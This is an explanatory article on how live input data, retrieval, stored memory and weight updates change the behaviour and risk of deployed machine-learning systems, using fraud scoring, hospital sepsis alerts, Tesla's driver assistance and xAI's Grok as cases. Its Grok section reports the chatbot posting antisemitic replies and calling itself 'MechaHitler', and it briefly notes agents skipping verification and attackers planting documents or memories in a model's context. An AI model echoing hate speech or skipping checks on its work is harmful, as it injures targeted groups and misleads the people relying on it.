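# How Live Input Data Changes the Behaviour and Risk of Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

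## How a deployed model depends on live data

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. Many machine-learning systems still depend on data after their release. A route planner needs traffic feeds, a factory monitor needs sensor readings, and a chatbot may answer from a web page it fetched a second earlier. Live data is data that reaches a system while it is in use and affects what it does. It can make the same product behave differently in November than in March, and make it more or less dangerous, even if its maker has released no update in between.

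### Training, weights and loss

A model is a mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a neural network, each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the network responds usefully.

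In supervised training, every example has a label, which is the correct answer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of fraud detection, where a model trains on past transactions and their labels. A loss function measures the model's error by comparing its output with the label and returning a number, which is zero for a perfect output and larger for a worse one. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the examples small.

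Once a model is deployed, people begin to rely on it for cases whose answers nobody knows yet. Large language models, which generate text, are mostly trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A frozen model's weights stay the same until the developer releases another version. In an updating model, live data changes the weights continuously or in short cycles.

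A decision by a deployed model has the form

**output = f(weights, input, context)**

where f is the model's design, which stays the same throughout. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them f gives probabilities over possible answers.) Context is everything a language model has to read when it produces an answer. Some of it may come from retrieval, a search that runs when a question arrives and copies relevant documents into the context. Some may come from stored memory, text that the system saved in earlier sessions and puts back later. Tool results, such as the answer to a database query, land there too. Strictly speaking the user's request is also part of the context. The formula lists it separately, as the input, so that one can ask what happens to the same request when the rest of the reading matter changes.

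In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out that once a language model's design is fixed, past experience can affect its later behaviour only through its context or its weights.

### A model that scores card payments

For example, a model that scores card payments for fraud takes as input a list of numbers describing one payment's amount, terminal, device and place. The label is "fraud" or "genuine". The model returns a score from 0 to 99, and every payment that scores 65 or more goes to a human reviewer. The model reads no documents, so its context is empty and the score depends only on the weights and the input.

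The scale comes from a service that the payments company Stripe describes in *Transaction risk prevention*. By default, the service treats scores of 65 and above as elevated risk and scores of 75 and above as high risk. It blocks high-risk payments. Elevated-risk payments go through, and on some plans they also enter a review queue. Stripe notes in *Review payments* that reviewers mostly look at payments that have already gone through. A reviewer who finds fraud will therefore often refund the payment rather than refuse it.

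Live data enters this system at several points, including the payment itself. Stripe's model uses hundreds of risk factors, some of which draw on activity across its whole network of businesses. The input for one purchase can therefore depend on what happened a minute ago at other businesses, and a fault in that data feed can change the score of an ordinary purchase.

Labels arrive well after the inputs they describe. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working system, only 1% of the affected cards had been blocked an hour after their first fraud, and 30% after a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. Investigators provide labels sooner, but they see only the transactions the model flagged. The detection system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) therefore combines two classifiers,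 one trained on the delayed labels and the other on investigators' verdicts on recent alerts, with an adjustable weighting between them.

The model's own decisions affect which labels exist. If it blocks a payment, no cardholder will ever dispute that payment, and nobody finds out whether the block was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this gap endogenous censoring and treats random audits as one way to get some of the missing labels. Stripe does something that looks similar when it alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its models and collect data for the next ones.

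### Three ways live data changes behaviour

With a subscript t for time, the formula separates the ways in which live data can alter what a system does.

A model with frozen weights can still produce different outputs as its input and context change, which can be written as outputₜ = f(weights, inputₜ, contextₜ). The weights have no time subscript t because they stay fixed. For example, a fraud-scoring model trained before a new kind of online marketplace opened will still score payments made there, based on what it learned from older examples. Similarly, a language model's output can change when it retrieves a different document today than it did yesterday.

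Live data changes a model's weights when the model is trained on it: weightsₜ₊₁ = update(weightsₜ, dataₜ). For example, after a fraud scorer trains on last week's confirmed frauds, a payment that scored 40 on Monday could score 70 on Friday, even though nothing about the payment has changed. How the update works depends on whether labels are available and how often the update runs.

A model's outputs can change the data it later receives. If a fraud scorer flags gift card purchases, thieves may switch to train tickets, which changes the payments it scores next. Performative prediction is the theory of models that influence what they predict. The effect can also occur without malice. In *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning*, machine-learning practitioner Eugene Yan describes a supermarket forecast that was too low. Stores ran out of stock, so sales matched the forecast.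 The model appeared very accurate, and it then learned from those sales.

All of this can happen at once in one system. For example, a fraud-scoring model that is updated during deployment scores new payments and trains on some of them, and its own scores help determine which ones it trains on.

### Risk at a given time

To say whether such changes do harm, one needs a measure that can move with time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a standard one. Let Pₜ be the distribution of the data at time t, that is, how often each combination of input and correct answer turns up. The risk at time t is the model's expected loss on data from that distribution:

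**Rₜ = E[loss(f(weights, input, context), correct answer)], with input and correct answer drawn from Pₜ**

E is the average over data drawn from Pₜ, and R₀ is the risk under the conditions before release. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use, which in this notation is a difference between P₀ and Pₜ.

Suppose a wrong verdict on a payment counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. At the time of testing, 98% of payments come from familiar kinds of shop, where the model is wrong 1% of the time, and 2% come from the new marketplace, where it is wrong 20% of the time. Then R₀ = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0138. By December the marketplace has grown to 20% of payments, and the risk is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.048, about three and a half times as high, although the model has not become worse at either kind of payment.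 If the extra payments had come from supermarkets that the model handles as well as other familiar shops, the distribution would also have shifted, but without raising the risk. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) bases its method on this distinction between harmful and harmless shifts, because an alarm that goes off at every change soon becomes useless.

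A test before release estimates R₀ by averaging the loss over a sample from P₀. Ten times as many test payments from the same weeks would make that estimate more precise but would provide no more information about the risk in December. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, describes a model that predicts flower purchases from July and August data. It works for several months and then fails badly around Valentine's Day. If a model keeps updating after release, the test results also become outdated because the tested weights are no longer in use. The operator of a fraud scorer can't measure today's risk immediately either, because most of today's frauds will not have labels until next week.

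Risk in this sense is narrower than risk in law. Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The two definitions differ whenever the loss function ignores severity. The 0-or-1 loss in my hypothetical example above does this, because it counts a missed five-euro fraud the same as a missed fraud that empties an account.

### Why operators want live data

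A system that ignored live data would be easier to test, but its information would become outdated. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing one fact in a language model's weights, such as who a country's head of state is, requires retraining or editing the model, which may harm its other abilities. Putting the fact into the context is far simpler. Fraud methods change faster than facts like this, and a fraud-scoring model that received no data about a new method would keep missing it.

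A deployed model may also need updating to suit local conditions. The manufacturer Bosch used a model to predict when machines would need maintenance, across 25 product configurations over five years. There was too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain the model from scratch. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, found that continual learning methods, which adapt a model to new configurations while preserving its performance on old ones, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Those alternatives included other ways of adapting a model, so the figure does not measure the gain over leaving a model unchanged.

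Mirtaheri and colleagues made that comparison for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They gave one model 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. Without any memory of earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. With its past attempts in the context, chosen by the best policy, it succeeded 49.4% of the time, and adding weight updates raised that to 51.6%. But the added context also often led the agent to skip inspecting and verifying the current task. Adding the weight updates helped restore those checks.

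Personalisation also depends on live data, because one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and preferences and contains nothing to distinguish them. Stored memory can supply the information specific to each user.

### Weights are not context

People say that a system "learns" both when it stores information and when its weights change, which causes much confusion. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article in the newsletter Gradient Flow, uses "continual learning" for stored memory, agents that revise their own instructions, and changes to the weights. But when a chatbot recalls a user's name, it has usually just looked the name up, without any change to its weights.

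Whether data is in a retrieval database or in the model's weights matters most when something has gone wrong. An operator can delete a harmful document from a retrieval database. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. However, an operator who keeps earlier versions of the model can remove the pattern by rolling back to one of them, but this also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

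Context is finite, and the model must process all of it for every answer. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) calculates that context grows in proportion to the number of past cases if a system keeps adding to its memory and reads all of it, but stays constant if the system retrieves a bounded amount. Information stored in the model's weights takes up no context, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another.

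Freezing a model keeps its weights from changing, but it doesn't determine what data the model will read later.

### Real-time updating and periodic retraining

"Real-time" is also ambiguous. Stripe scores each payment in real time, meaning that it returns the score while the customer waits. A model can do this for years with the same weights. In real-time updating, the weights change as data arrives, perhaps after every example. In periodic retraining, the developer collects data for a while, then trains a new version and replaces the old one.

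A model can learn from live data and still have fixed weights between releases, as one coding model from Cursor, a code editor company, does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the team collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into a training signal and computes new weights. The team then tests the candidate and deploys it if the results are good. Each version is therefore tested before users get it, whereas updating a model after every example leaves no pause for testing unless the operator builds one in. When Cursor described similar training for its autocomplete model, it contrasted its frequent releases with those of most other providers, who released a new model every few months.

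Running a model and training it may not remain separate. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open language model access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model edited its weights without a training run and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen.

### Adaptiveness in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers both frozen models and models that update after deployment. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "may" to mean that a system can have the capacity to learn in use but does not need it to count as an AI system. A bank therefore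 cannot take its fraud-scoring model outside the definition by freezing it. The Act's rules on changes and documentation determine what it requires of a system that updates.

In its guidelines, the Commission describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may produce a different result than before. A change of weights plainly fits that description. It is less clear whether stored memory does. A model with frozen weights and a growing memory can also answer the same question differently from month to month, but the description does not mention weights or context. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

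The Act also distinguishes training data, used to fit a system's learnable parameters, from input data, on which the system bases an output. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, on Eduverse, reproduces both definitions from the consolidated text of July 2026. In a fraud scorer that is updated on new data, the same card payment can be input data when the customer pays and training data ten days later, when the bank knows whether it was fraud.

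## Fixed models whose inputs change

A bank's fraud-scoring model with fixed weights gives the same input the same score in March and in December. Its risk can still rise, because its inputs depend on customers, shops, thieves and the computers that supply the data. After a year without updates, the model may miss far more fraud than it did in testing.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the model's input and y for the correct answer. For card payments, P(x) is then how often each kind of payment occurs, P(y) is how common fraud is overall, and P(y|x) is the chance of fraud given what the payment looks like. The distribution of inputs and answers together splits into factors in two ways:

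**P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)**

The usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor moves.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. In August many of a bank's customers travel, and payments at foreign terminals rise from 3% to 12% of the total. A hotel bill of a given size in a given country is as likely to be fraud as it was in spring. But if the scorer learned from few such payments and often gets them wrong, it now makes about four times as many of those mistakes. The growth of the new online marketplace was also a covariate shift.

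Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. In fraud detection, this means that the proportion of payments that are fraudulent changes, but fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. This could happen after a data breach at a large retailer, if thieves use the stolen card numbers in the same ways as before and fraud rises from 1% of payments to 10%.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), which means that the right prediction for the same input changes. Suppose a bank's customers buy 20 euros of phone credit 10,000 times a week, and 10 of those purchases are fraud. The bank's fraud model gives every purchase a score of 12 and lets it through. Then a gang starts testing stolen cards with exactly this purchase, while some honest customers move to monthly contracts. The weekly total is still 10,000, but 400 of the purchases are now fraud, and the model misses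 them all because it still gives each one a score of 12.

An operator can see the August travellers in the inputs on the day they leave. The phone-credit fraud leaves no trace there, because the inputs look exactly as they always did, and the bank has to wait for labels. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies on monitoring, conclude that concept shift usually makes a model worse and is hard to detect. (They call it concept drift. They also use the term "prediction drift", which means a change in the model's outputs and is easy to confuse with label shift. A scorer's outputs can drift while the true share of fraud stays put.)

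Real events usually fall into more than one category, and the categories overlap even in theory. Label shift nearly always changes P(y|x) as well. Suppose that fraud makes up 10% of payments and that half of all payments with a certain description are fraud. The description raises the odds of fraud from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, multiplying them by nine. If fraud falls to 1% of payments, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and nine times that is 1 to 11, or a chance of about 8%. A fixed model that correctly put the chance at 50% before the fall would now give a figure six times too high.

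### How the fraud rate changes the worth of an alert

The same arithmetic decides how far a reviewer can rely on an alert. Suppose the scorer catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest payments. Under label shift these two percentages stay fixed, because each describes how the model treats one class of payment and the payments within each class look as they did before. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, does not stay fixed. If π is the share of payments that are fraud, then

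**precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))**

For 10,000 payments, the counts come out as follows.

| | Fraud is 10% of payments | Fraud is 1% of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 1,000 | 100 |
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Honest payments flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Alerts | 1,350 | 585 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 550 | 505 |

When fraud is 10% of payments, a reviewer sees one false alarm for every two frauds caught. At 1%, the same model with the same threshold produces five or six false alarms for every fraud caught. To bring precision back to 67% while still catching 90% of frauds, the bank would have to wrongly flag only about 0.45% of honest payments instead of 5%. It can raise the threshold without changing the model's weights, but the model would then miss more fraud.

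The average loss does not show this change. If every wrong verdict counts as 1, the risk falls slightly, from 0.055 when fraud is common to 0.0505 when it is rare, even though the alerts become much less useful. The reverse change is more dangerous. If fraud climbs from 1% to 10%, the number of missed frauds goes up tenfold, but the average loss hardly moves and precision rises from 15% to 67%. A bank that watched only precision would think the scorer had improved.

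### Hospital models at new sites and in later years

The same arithmetic applies to hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that most patients never develop. Hundreds of US hospitals score patients for sepsis with a model from Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the model's second version and found that only 14.5% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 25.

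The model did very well by another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which was 0.86. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on how common the condition is, so a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts. The results also depend on how predictions are counted, because the model scores each patient repeatedly during a stay. When the study treated every prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and precision to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. According to the study, clinicians might tire of alerts at that rate and stop responding to them.

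The model's performance also depends on where a hospital uses it. In an earlier test on 35,076 emergency department visits, the AUC was 0.90. The sample that gave 0.86 also included inpatients, which the study suggests may explain the gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 inpatient encounters in four large US health systems. It found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, large differences between institutions, and low precision. Differences between patients may not fully explain this variation, since hospitals also differ in what they record and when. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, but notes that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. They could miss poor performance like that of the model's first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*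 cites research on admitted patients in which that version caught only 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* examines the effect of time alone by testing a model that was never retrained. The researchers trained the model on records from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient, using information staff record when the patient arrives at the emergency department. They then ran it unchanged through the years 2018 to 2023. Its AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily bed error, the gap between the beds it predicted and the beds needed, rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

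These results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, whereas a bed forecast adds up their probabilities of admission. Suppose 100 patients arrive and the model overestimates each one's chance of admission by seven percentage points. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the hospital prepares seven beds too many. The rise from 0.04 probably overstates somewhat how much the model worsened, because 0.04 was the error on the records used to train it. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Retraining the model every six months raised the average AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892.

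Vela and colleagues examined 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields and found that models degraded over time in 91% of them, a figure that is frequently repeated. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which reports the result, cautions that it does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and treats decline over time as a risk that may not materialise. The admission model supports this caution, since it declined on one measure and improved on another over the same six years.

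Some causes are mundane. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* mentions updated treatment guidelines, which produce a concept shift by changing how a patient's data relates to the outcome. It also mentions new laboratory instruments, which can change the recorded measurements even when patients are as ill as before.

### Faults in the supply of data

Leest and colleagues call a change "natural" when it comes from outside influences such as customers or markets, and "unnatural" when it comes from a fault in the data, such as a broken pipeline (the software that collects raw data and turns it into the model's input). The distinction doesn't affect the scorer's next output, because a wrong number has the same effect as a correct one, but it matters a great deal to the person who has to repair the system.

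Missing data is the simplest fault. A fraud scorer might use the number of payments made with a card in the past hour, because thieves tend to spend fast. If the service that counts those payments goes down and the software fills the gap with a zero, every stolen card appears unused for that hour. A crash would alert someone, but *Machine Learning Monitoring, Part 3*, a guide from the monitoring-software company Evidently AI, points out that programmers often write code to carry on after an error, so the model may run on incomplete input without anyone noticing.

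Stale data is harder to spot because each value is plausible on its own. The guide's example is a broken temperature sensor that keeps returning its last measurement. A reading of 21 degrees is unremarkable, and the fault becomes apparent only when the reading does not change for several hours. In a fraud system, a list of stolen cards that stopped updating on Friday would look normal on Sunday, but it would not include any cards stolen over the weekend.

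Units and formats also change, often because someone upstream intended an improvement. Evidently AI mentions temperatures that switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit and dates that switch between day-first and month-first. If a supplier starts sending amounts in cents, a 12-euro lunch is read as a 1,200-euro purchase, and the flood of alerts will soon lead someone to the cause. Swapped dates are harder to notice. In a non-leap year, swapping day and month makes 221 dates impossible, and the software may reject them. Another 12, such as 5 May, stay correct. The remaining 132 become valid but wrong dates, so a card issued on 3 April appears to be a month older than it is.

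Changes to categories cause similar problems. The guide describes a shop catalogue in which "mobile phone" belonged to electronics and "phone case" to accessories, until someone moved both into a new category called "mobile". The new category mixed expensive goods with cheap ones, which the old categories had kept separate. Occasionally a new value is legitimate and the code still fails on it. A bank's discounts had never exceeded 50% during training. When the marketing team entered 100% for a free offer, a calculation that depended on the discount returned negative numbers.

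One model's output may also be another model's input. For example, a fraud scorer might use a separate model's estimate of whether a customer is using their own phone. If a new phone operating system makes that estimate less accurate, the fraud scorer receives bad input even though every database and network connection is working properly.

Many of these faults affect only some of the data, such as records from customers in one region or on one operating system. Suppose a scorer is wrong on 1% of payments, and a fault doubles that rate for the 3% of payments that come through one version of an app. The overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.03%, which nobody would notice, although customers using that version get twice as many wrong verdicts. Leest and colleagues observe that failures often occur in small subsets and stay invisible in overall figures.

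They also give an example of one symptom with several possible causes. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and page visits by younger users suddenly drop. Perhaps a marketing campaign has brought in more older shoppers for a few weeks, in which case the engineers can wait. Perhaps a competitor's sale has changed what younger users do, and the model needs retraining. Or perhaps someone changed the format of the visit logs, and the pipeline needs repair. Retraining in this last case would fit the model to corrupted data, and it would be wrong again once someone fixed the logs. Statistical tests can detect the drop, but engineers need other evidence, such as error logs and the dates of the campaign, to choose between the explanations.

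### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

A working camera can still deliver a bad picture. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs in poor visibility. NHTSA opened the inquiry because of four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By the time the preliminary stage ended on 18 March 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

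Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. Tesla's earlier cars also used radar, which the company began to phase out in mid-2021. Tesla changes FSD through software updates. When a car turns west into a low sun between updates, its software stays the same but P(x), the mix of images from its cameras, changes.

Better training can help with some poor images. But if fog completely hides the car ahead, the image is the same as one of an empty foggy road, and no choice of weights can distinguish them. The system then has to detect that its view is poor and warn the driver in time. Tesla built software to do this, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, and the alleged defect is in that software. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.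 Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving. It distinguishes them from conditions a car can deal with itself, such as ordinary rain (with wipers) and darkness (with headlights). NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene. It asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how much time passes between when an obstruction first appears to the cameras, when the system recognises it, and when the system alerts the driver. These questions concern risk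 under particular inputs, which an average over all driving would hide.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting removes the problem of glare, and the July letter requests the test results.

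The nine crashes support the conclusion that the same warning failure occurred repeatedly under ordinary bad conditions, but they are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for the miles that Tesla's cars drive each month in each mode, but a crash rate for fog would also require the miles driven in fog.

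NHTSA moved its inquiry to the second stage, an engineering analysis, in March 2026. It widened the scope from about 2.4 million vehicles to about 3.2 million and added six more recent incidents for review. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would decide whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. In August the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or of an end to the inquiry.

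### Language models and their context

A card-scoring model takes a fixed set of numeric fields as input, while a language model accepts almost any kind of text, including instructions as well as facts. A language model's behaviour can therefore change much more from one day to the next, even when its weights stay the same.

Suppose the bank gives its fraud reviewers an assistant built on a frozen language model. A reviewer asks whether to refund a disputed payment, and the model bases its recommendation on passages that the software retrieves from the bank's documents. When the bank replaces its refund guide, the recommendations can change as early as the next question. They can also change when nobody edits a document, such as when a change to the search software makes last year's guide rank above the current one.

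Stored memory carries information from one case to another. After a dispute about a travel agency, the system might save a note that customers often fail to recognise the agency's name on their statements. When the agency comes up again, the software adds the note to the context, which makes the model less likely to recommend treating the payment as fraud. This helps if the note is right, but misleads the reviewer if the agency's customers really are victims of fraud the next time. Even a correct note can do harm if it leads the model to skip checks on the current case, as past attempts often did in experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues.

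Tool results, such as an answer from the payments database, can have the same faults as other data feeds, including stale values and changed units. A stale value causes one wrong score in a scorer, but an assistant that works in several steps may use it to choose its next query and then to fill in a refund form, so a single fault can affect a series of actions. The assistant may also produce a fluent justification, which makes the mistake harder for a reviewer to spot.

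All this material enters the same context as the developer's instructions, and the model's output depends on the combination. Attackers exploit this by planting documents and memories. A document that is harmless under one set of instructions may be harmful under another, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found in July 2025.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X, where users can summon it by writing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

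xAI published an explanation a few days later, which *groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code upstream of the bot. The update unintentionally added a set of retired instructions to the ones that Grok was already getting. xAI says that this was independent of the underlying language model, so by its account the weights had nothing to do with it.

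xAI experimented by removing parts of the text to find out which instructions were responsible. It identified three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) also quotes on his blog. They were instructions to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines together made Grok prioritise matching the earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly. Where a thread contained hate speech, Grok's replies reinforced it.

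Users' posts therefore supplied much of the content, and the retired instructions determined what Grok did with it. X also had extremist posts on 6 July, but they did not produce this result. Before release, xAI had tested the model by itself and then with its instructions and tools, against a range of the kinds of people who use X. But the bot's context changed at 11 p.m. on 7 July, and those tests had covered only the earlier context.

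The update was live for 16 hours. xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. The company then deleted the added instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the replies, to confirm that the problem was gone.

This is xAI's account of its own failure, and some of it is hard for outsiders to check. A few days before the incident, Musk announced an update he said would significantly improve Grok's answers, and xAI's explanation does not say whether that update played a part. Musk also blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the threads full of hate speech better than it fits the unprompted replies. xAI says that no other services using its models "were affected". If this refers to the fault, it is strong evidence that the weights did not cause the failure, but the sentence follows one about switching off the bot and may refer only to the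 shutdown.

A fault of this kind can affect many replies in 16 hours. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. They found that Grok answered 62% of such requests over three months. At those rates, it would post about 420,000 replies in 16 hours. The number in July was probably lower, because xAI opened the feature to all users only in early August. Most replies also reach few people, and half of those sampled had 20 views or fewer after two days.

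### What deleting a document leaves behind

xAI could end the fault by deleting a few lines of text, but the consequences lasted longer. By the middle of July the "MechaHitler" episode had become a viral meme, and xAI found that Grok 4, its newest model at the time, was picking it up. Willison quotes the company's explanation. When a user asked the model for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the internet, found the meme and answered accordingly. The instructions that had caused the original incident were already gone.

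This time xAI could not delete the pages because they belonged to other people, so it changed the instructions to tell the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching when asked about it. It later extended the rule to cases where users explicitly ask for a search. An operator can fix such a problem in its own collection by removing the bad document, but on the open web it can only change what the model searches for and how the model treats the results.

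Even when an operator can delete a false document from its own collection, the document may already have affected the system's decisions and saved notes. Suppose that on Monday someone at the bank uploads a refund guide that requires a second approval only above 5,000 euros, when the true limit is 500. By Thursday, when the bank notices and deletes the guide, the assistant has helped to approve 40 refunds that a second person should have checked. Its searches now return the correct guide, but on Tuesday it saved a note about one of those cases, stating that refunds of this size don't need a second approval. The software still adds that note to the context in similar cases, and searching the memory for "5,000" would not find it. To remove it reliably, the bank needs a record of which documents were in the model's context when it wrote each note, and must also check any later notes that drew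 on this one.

The 40 refunds are a separate problem. Some will have been correct anyway, and the bank can ask for the others back, but some customers will have spent the money. The card scorer is easier to put right after a fault in its feed because it stores nothing between payments. Once the feed works again, its scores are as good as before, but a customer whose card it blocked at a hotel desk an hour earlier will still have had to look for another way to pay.

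## Models that update their weights from live data

Unlike a frozen fraud scorer, an updating model may not recover when someone repairs a broken data feed. If it trains for an hour on amounts in cents that it treats as euros, its weights change, and it will apply the changed weights to the correct data that follows. Lasting changes also make updating useful, because a model that learns to recognise a new kind of fraud today will still recognise it tomorrow.

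The three main methods of updating train on different signals. Online learning uses correct answers, test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs, and reinforcement learning from users relies on a reward that the developer computes from their reactions. Many of each method's problems come from its signal.

### One step of online learning

In online learning, a model updates with each new observation instead of training once on historical data. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), a study of chip manufacturing, recommends online learning where conditions keep changing, because a model trained only on past data gradually stops matching current conditions.

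The simplest way to update weights from live data is gradient descent on one example at a time. For each weight, the gradient contains a number that measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The update moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales that distance.

Take a fraud scorer with a single feature, x, which is 1 if the customer has never used the shop before and 0 otherwise. It multiplies x by a weight, adds a second adjustable number called the bias, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

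**z = weight × x + bias, score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)**

Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to score payments for fraud, with a weight of 2, a bias of −3 and a learning rate of 0.5, and reviews every payment that scores 0.25 or more. A customer pays at a new shop, so the input is 1 and z = 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. This gives a score of 0.27, so the payment goes to a reviewer, who finds it legitimate and labels it 0.

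With the loss function that people normally use for this model, the gradient for the weight is (score − label) × x, and for the bias it is score − label. Here both are 0.27, so the update is:

**new weight = 2 − 0.5 × 0.27 = 1.87**

**new bias = −3 − 0.5 × 0.27 = −3.13**

For the next identical payment, z is −1.27 and the score is 0.22, so when another customer makes that payment, nobody reviews it. If the first customer had not made their payment, the second customer's would have gone to the reviewer. The first customer's data has changed how the bank treats the second, which also gives a thief a reason to make a few honest purchases before a fraudulent one.

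A fraud label would have moved the score much further, because the error would have been 0.73 instead of 0.27. The next identical payment would have scored 0.43, and bringing the score back below the threshold would then have taken three legitimate payments in a row.

The score for payments at familiar shops also falls, from 0.047 to 0.042, although the first payment was unrelated to them. Their score depends only on the bias, which all payments share.

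### Learning rates, late labels and lag

A learning rate of 0.5 is far too high for a real fraud scorer. If 10% of payments at new shops are fraud and the model correctly scores them at 0.10, a single fraud raises the score to 0.21. The estimate more than doubles because of one event that the model should have expected. At a learning rate of 0.005, the same fraud raises the score only to 0.101, but if the true rate doubles, the model needs roughly a hundred times as many payments to catch up. No learning rate removes this trade-off, because a single fraud could be either chance or the start of a real increase.

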